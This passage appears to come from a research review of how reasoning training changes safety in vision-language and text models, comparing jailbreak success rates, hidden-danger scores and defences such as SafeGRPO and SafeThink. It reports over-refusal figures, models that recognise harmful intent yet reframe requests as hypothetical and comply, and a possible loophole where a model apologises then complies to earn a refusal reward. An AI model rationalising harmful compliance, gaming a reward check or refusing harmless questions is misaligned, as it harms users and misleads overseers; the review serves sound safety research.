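Most of the loss in safety occurred on plain requests. Jailbreaks already worked well on most of the base models, so training could make them only slightly less safe under attack. Mulberry-Llama became slightly safer on plain requests but clearly less safe under jailbreaks, so it is a doubtful example of reasoning training that improves safety. The abstract of *SafeMLRM* reports a rise of 37.44% "under adversarial attacks", but the average ratings behind the study's main comparison are close to the ratings for plain requests.

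Results also differ widely by category. For requests about illegal activity, the rating rose from 0.04 for Qwen2.5-VL to 3.03 for R1-Onevision. For financial advice, it was 4.04 before reasoning training and 4.35 after, which suggests that the test counts much ordinary advice as harmful. Fang and colleagues also gave the reasoning models a prompt template that separates reasoning from answer, but describe no such template for the base models, so some of the increase may come from the prompt.

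### Jailbreaks and hidden dangers

Lou and colleagues compared seven open reasoning models with their base models on three jailbreak tests and two separate tests of the ability to detect danger. One of the danger tests, SIUO, contains 167 items in which the image and the text are each harmless alone but unsafe together. Higher SIUO scores indicate safer responses.

| Reasoning model | Training | Average change in attack success rate | Change in SIUO score |
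|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | Supervised | +30.2 | −10.2 |
| Mulberry-Llama | Supervised | +15.1 | +0.6 |
| LlamaV-o1 | Supervised | +9.0 | −3.2 |
| R1-Onevision | Cold start, then RL | +12.6 | −12.6 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | Cold start, then RL | +10.6 | +10.9 |
| LMM-R1 | RL | +3.9 | −3.0 |
| MM-Eureka | RL | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The attack success rate rose by an average of 11.53 points. The SIUO score fell by an average of only 2.5 points, and Kimi-VL-Thinking's score rose by 10.9 points, which is 18 more safe responses.

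Scores on MSSBench, the other test of noticing danger, hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that the skill survived. Half of the test's situations are safe and half are dangerous, so a model that treats every situation as safe scores 50. All the open models scored between 48 and 55 both before and after reasoning training, so they had almost no skill to lose. Kimi-VL-Thinking improved on the chat part of the test by handling 23.7% of the dangerous situations correctly, up from 8.7%, but its score on safe ones fell from 91.7% to 83.3%.

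### Why reasoning could have both effects

To notice a hidden danger, the model has to infer what the picture shows, what the user intends to do, and what would happen if the user did it. Written reasoning lets it work through these steps, as it does in a geometry problem.

A jailbreak disguises a harmful task as an ordinary one, and reasoning training has taught the model to break tasks into steps and finish them. Lou and colleagues found responses in which the model recognized the harmful intent, then described the request as hypothetical or educational and fulfilled it. Fang and colleagues report that when the reasoning was harmful, the answer was also harmful in 90.9% of cases.

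The first words of a response may also affect whether a model refuses. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* cites work by Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training can act mainly on the opening tokens. A model that has learned to describe the picture first puts that description where a refusal would normally appear.

To isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning, the same study turned thinking mode on and off in Qwen3, a text model, without changing its parameters. With thinking on, the share of harmful answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the 0.6B model, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7B, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4B and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8B. Reasoning made these models somewhat less safe, but the effect was small in the larger two.

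### Whether reinforcement learning does the damage

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), attributes the loss of safety to RL objectives that put accuracy before safety. The comparison by Lou and colleagues suggests a different cause. The attack success rate rose by an average of 18.1 points in the three models with supervised training only, 11.6 in the two with a cold start and RL, and 1.6 in the two with RL only.

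These groups also differ in their base models. All three supervised models come from Llama 3.2 Vision, which had the lowest attack success rates of the base models and therefore the most room to get worse. Comparing R1-Onevision with LMM-R1 is fairer, because their Qwen2.5-VL base models started within about one point of each other on every jailbreak test. R1-Onevision, which had a cold start, got worse by 12.6 points, while LMM-R1, which had none, got worse by 3.9, although the two also differ in size and training data.

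The best evidence that RL weakens refusal comes from the Qwen version of MM-Eureka in *SafeMLRM*, whose harmfulness rating on plain requests more than doubled even though it had no cold start. Lou and colleagues tested a different version, built on InternVL2.5, and only on jailbreaks and hidden dangers, so the two studies do not contradict each other. RL may do little further harm under jailbreaks but still weaken refusal of plain requests.

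Text models allow a closer comparison. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) used five collections of harmful requests to test models before and after training. Verifiable-reward RL lowered the share of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points on average, while supervised training on reasoning raised it by 24.75 points. They conclude that RL preserves safety.

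The average for RL hides increases in harmful responses, though, because it includes two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That base model gave harmful responses to 62.6% of the requests in the largest collection, and the rates fell to 52.6% and 38.0% after RL. In the other four comparisons on that collection, the rate rose by 0.6 to 5.8 points. The largest rise was for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the base of both supervised models.

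| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Harmful responses to 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.9% |
| RL on mathematics | 15.7% |
| OpenThinker (supervised) | 27.5% |
| s1.1 (supervised) | 50.3% |

The rise after RL is unlikely to be chance, since the standard errors are about one point, but it is much smaller than the rise after supervised training. The supervised models also trained on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

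Cho and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem. If r is one course that a response can take, g(r) its chance of earning the reward and β the weight of the drift penalty, the ideal trained model chooses r with a probability proportional to

original probability of r × exp( g(r) / β )

If refusing and complying are equally likely to earn the reward, training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, so the refusal rate stays the same. The theorem assumes that training reaches this ideal result. It also treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't account for the possibility that training on geometry problems weakens refusal, as it can weaken other skills.

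RL for other purposes can weaken safety considerably. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) trained text models to use a search engine. The trained models still refused most plain harmful requests, but when a prompt pushed them to search first, they made a series of harmful searches. Both GRPO and the older Proximal Policy Optimization made the models' searches less safe than those of the instruction-tuned models, and GRPO had the larger effect.

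*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compared the released training stages of OLMo 3, a 7B text model that has an ordinary version (Instruct) and a reasoning version (Think). The table shows the share of harmful answers on two tests.

| Stage | SORRY-Bench: Instruct, Think | AILuminate: Instruct, Think |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 3.0%, 8.9% | 4.8%, 13.8% |
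| After RL | 3.9%, 7.6% | 9.8%, 15.3% |

The reasoning version was already less safe after supervised training, but the gap had narrowed on both tests by the end of RL. A preference-training stage between supervised training and RL raised the rate in both versions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of RL. The researchers also warn that the versions differ in data and objectives.

The evidence suggests that supervised imitation of reasoning is the larger cause and that RL has a smaller, less consistent effect. Most of the controlled evidence comes from text models. None of these studies measured refusal in the same vision-language model both after its cold start and after RL. OpenMMReasoner and ReVisual-R1 would suit such a test, since Li and colleagues have already compared the released stages of both models on vision and reasoning.

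### Safety data and safety rewards

One fix is to train the model on reasoning about safety. Lou and colleagues built a set of 4,394 examples, 977 of them harmless. DeepSeek-R1, a text model, wrote the reasoning from a description of each image and a set of safety rules. After supervised training on these examples, R1-Onevision's attack success rate fell from 72.2% to 15.8% on FigStep and from 79.6% to 21.8% on MM-SafetyBench, and its SIUO score rose from 17.3 to 71.3. Training on the same answers without the reasoning produced most of the improvement, lowering the FigStep rate to 20.8% and raising the SIUO score to 63.5.

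Such training can make a model refuse too often. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied several repairs to Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a newer model than those above. The last column shows how often it refused harmless questions from MOSSBench, a test of oversensitivity. VLGuard is a supervised safety dataset with short answers.

| Training | Safety score, average of three jailbreak tests | SIUO | Harmless questions refused |
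|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 89.9 | 27.0% |
| VLGuard | 96.9 | 90.4 | 98.3% |
| Think in Safety | 97.9 | 91.3 | 68.7% |
| SafeGRPO | 99.2 | 93.9 | 24.3% |

The untreated model did far better than the older models. No open model in the study by Lou and colleagues scored above 38 on SIUO. Differences in scoring may explain part of this gap, but a model can evidently reason well and still refuse harmful requests often. Without a comparison to the same model before its reasoning training, the scores do not show whether that training still reduces safety.

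SafeGRPO puts safety into the RL reward. The model labels the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, then answers or refuses. If the format is correct, the reward is

0.5 · labels + 0.5 · behaviour

The label score is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. Otherwise it is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right. The behaviour score is 1 if the label for the combination is right and the model refuses or answers as it should. A model that labels everything correctly but answers a harmful request gets 0.5 overall. One that refuses a harmless request because it mislabelled the combination gets 0. This scoring explains why training did not increase needless refusals.

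The program recognizes a refusal by words such as "sorry" or "cannot", so in principle a model could earn the behaviour score by apologizing and then complying. Rong and colleagues report that their method does not sacrifice general capabilities. For text models, *Beyond SFT* (2025) likewise found that safety RL led to better reasoning scores than supervised safety training. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) also trains vision-language models with safety rewards and has them reflect on and correct unsafe responses during RL. It reports competitive helpfulness, but this does not show that reasoning accuracy was unchanged.

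RL can make a model safer only if the model produces some safe responses to reinforce. In *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025), safety RL alone raised the average share of safe responses to three jailbreaks from 43.9% to 81.6%, while supervised safety training alone raised it to 90.2%. On one of the jailbreaks, RL alone reached only 59.5%, supervised training alone reached 90.5%, and the two combined reached 97.0%. The effect of RL on refusal therefore depends on what it rewards, and RL does not inherently weaken refusal.

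### Steering the first steps

SafeThink, a method by Ghosal and colleagues, leaves the trained model unchanged. A separate safety model scores each reasoning step as the trained model writes it. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and lets the trained model continue. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

The table compares averages over five reasoning models, including R1-Onevision and Vision-R1. An attack counts as successful if any of three responses contains harmful content in its reasoning or answer. As with pass@k, the extra attempts make success rates higher than in single-response tests.

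| Defence | Attack success rate | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Skip the reasoning | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Shorten the reasoning | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| Fixed safety sentence at the start | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

Skipping the reasoning removed less than a third of the successful attacks and lowered accuracy by nine points, so written reasoning is not the only problem. The success of such a short reminder suggests that the models can still refuse but rarely start to do so on their own. When the researchers sampled up to 20 candidates for the next step without the reminder, even the best one stayed below the safety threshold.

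SafeThink lowered accuracy on MathVista by only 0.05 points, but MathVista is an easy test because its mathematics questions are unlikely to trigger a safety monitor. Harmless questions about medicines or weapons would better show whether the method also interrupts harmless reasoning.
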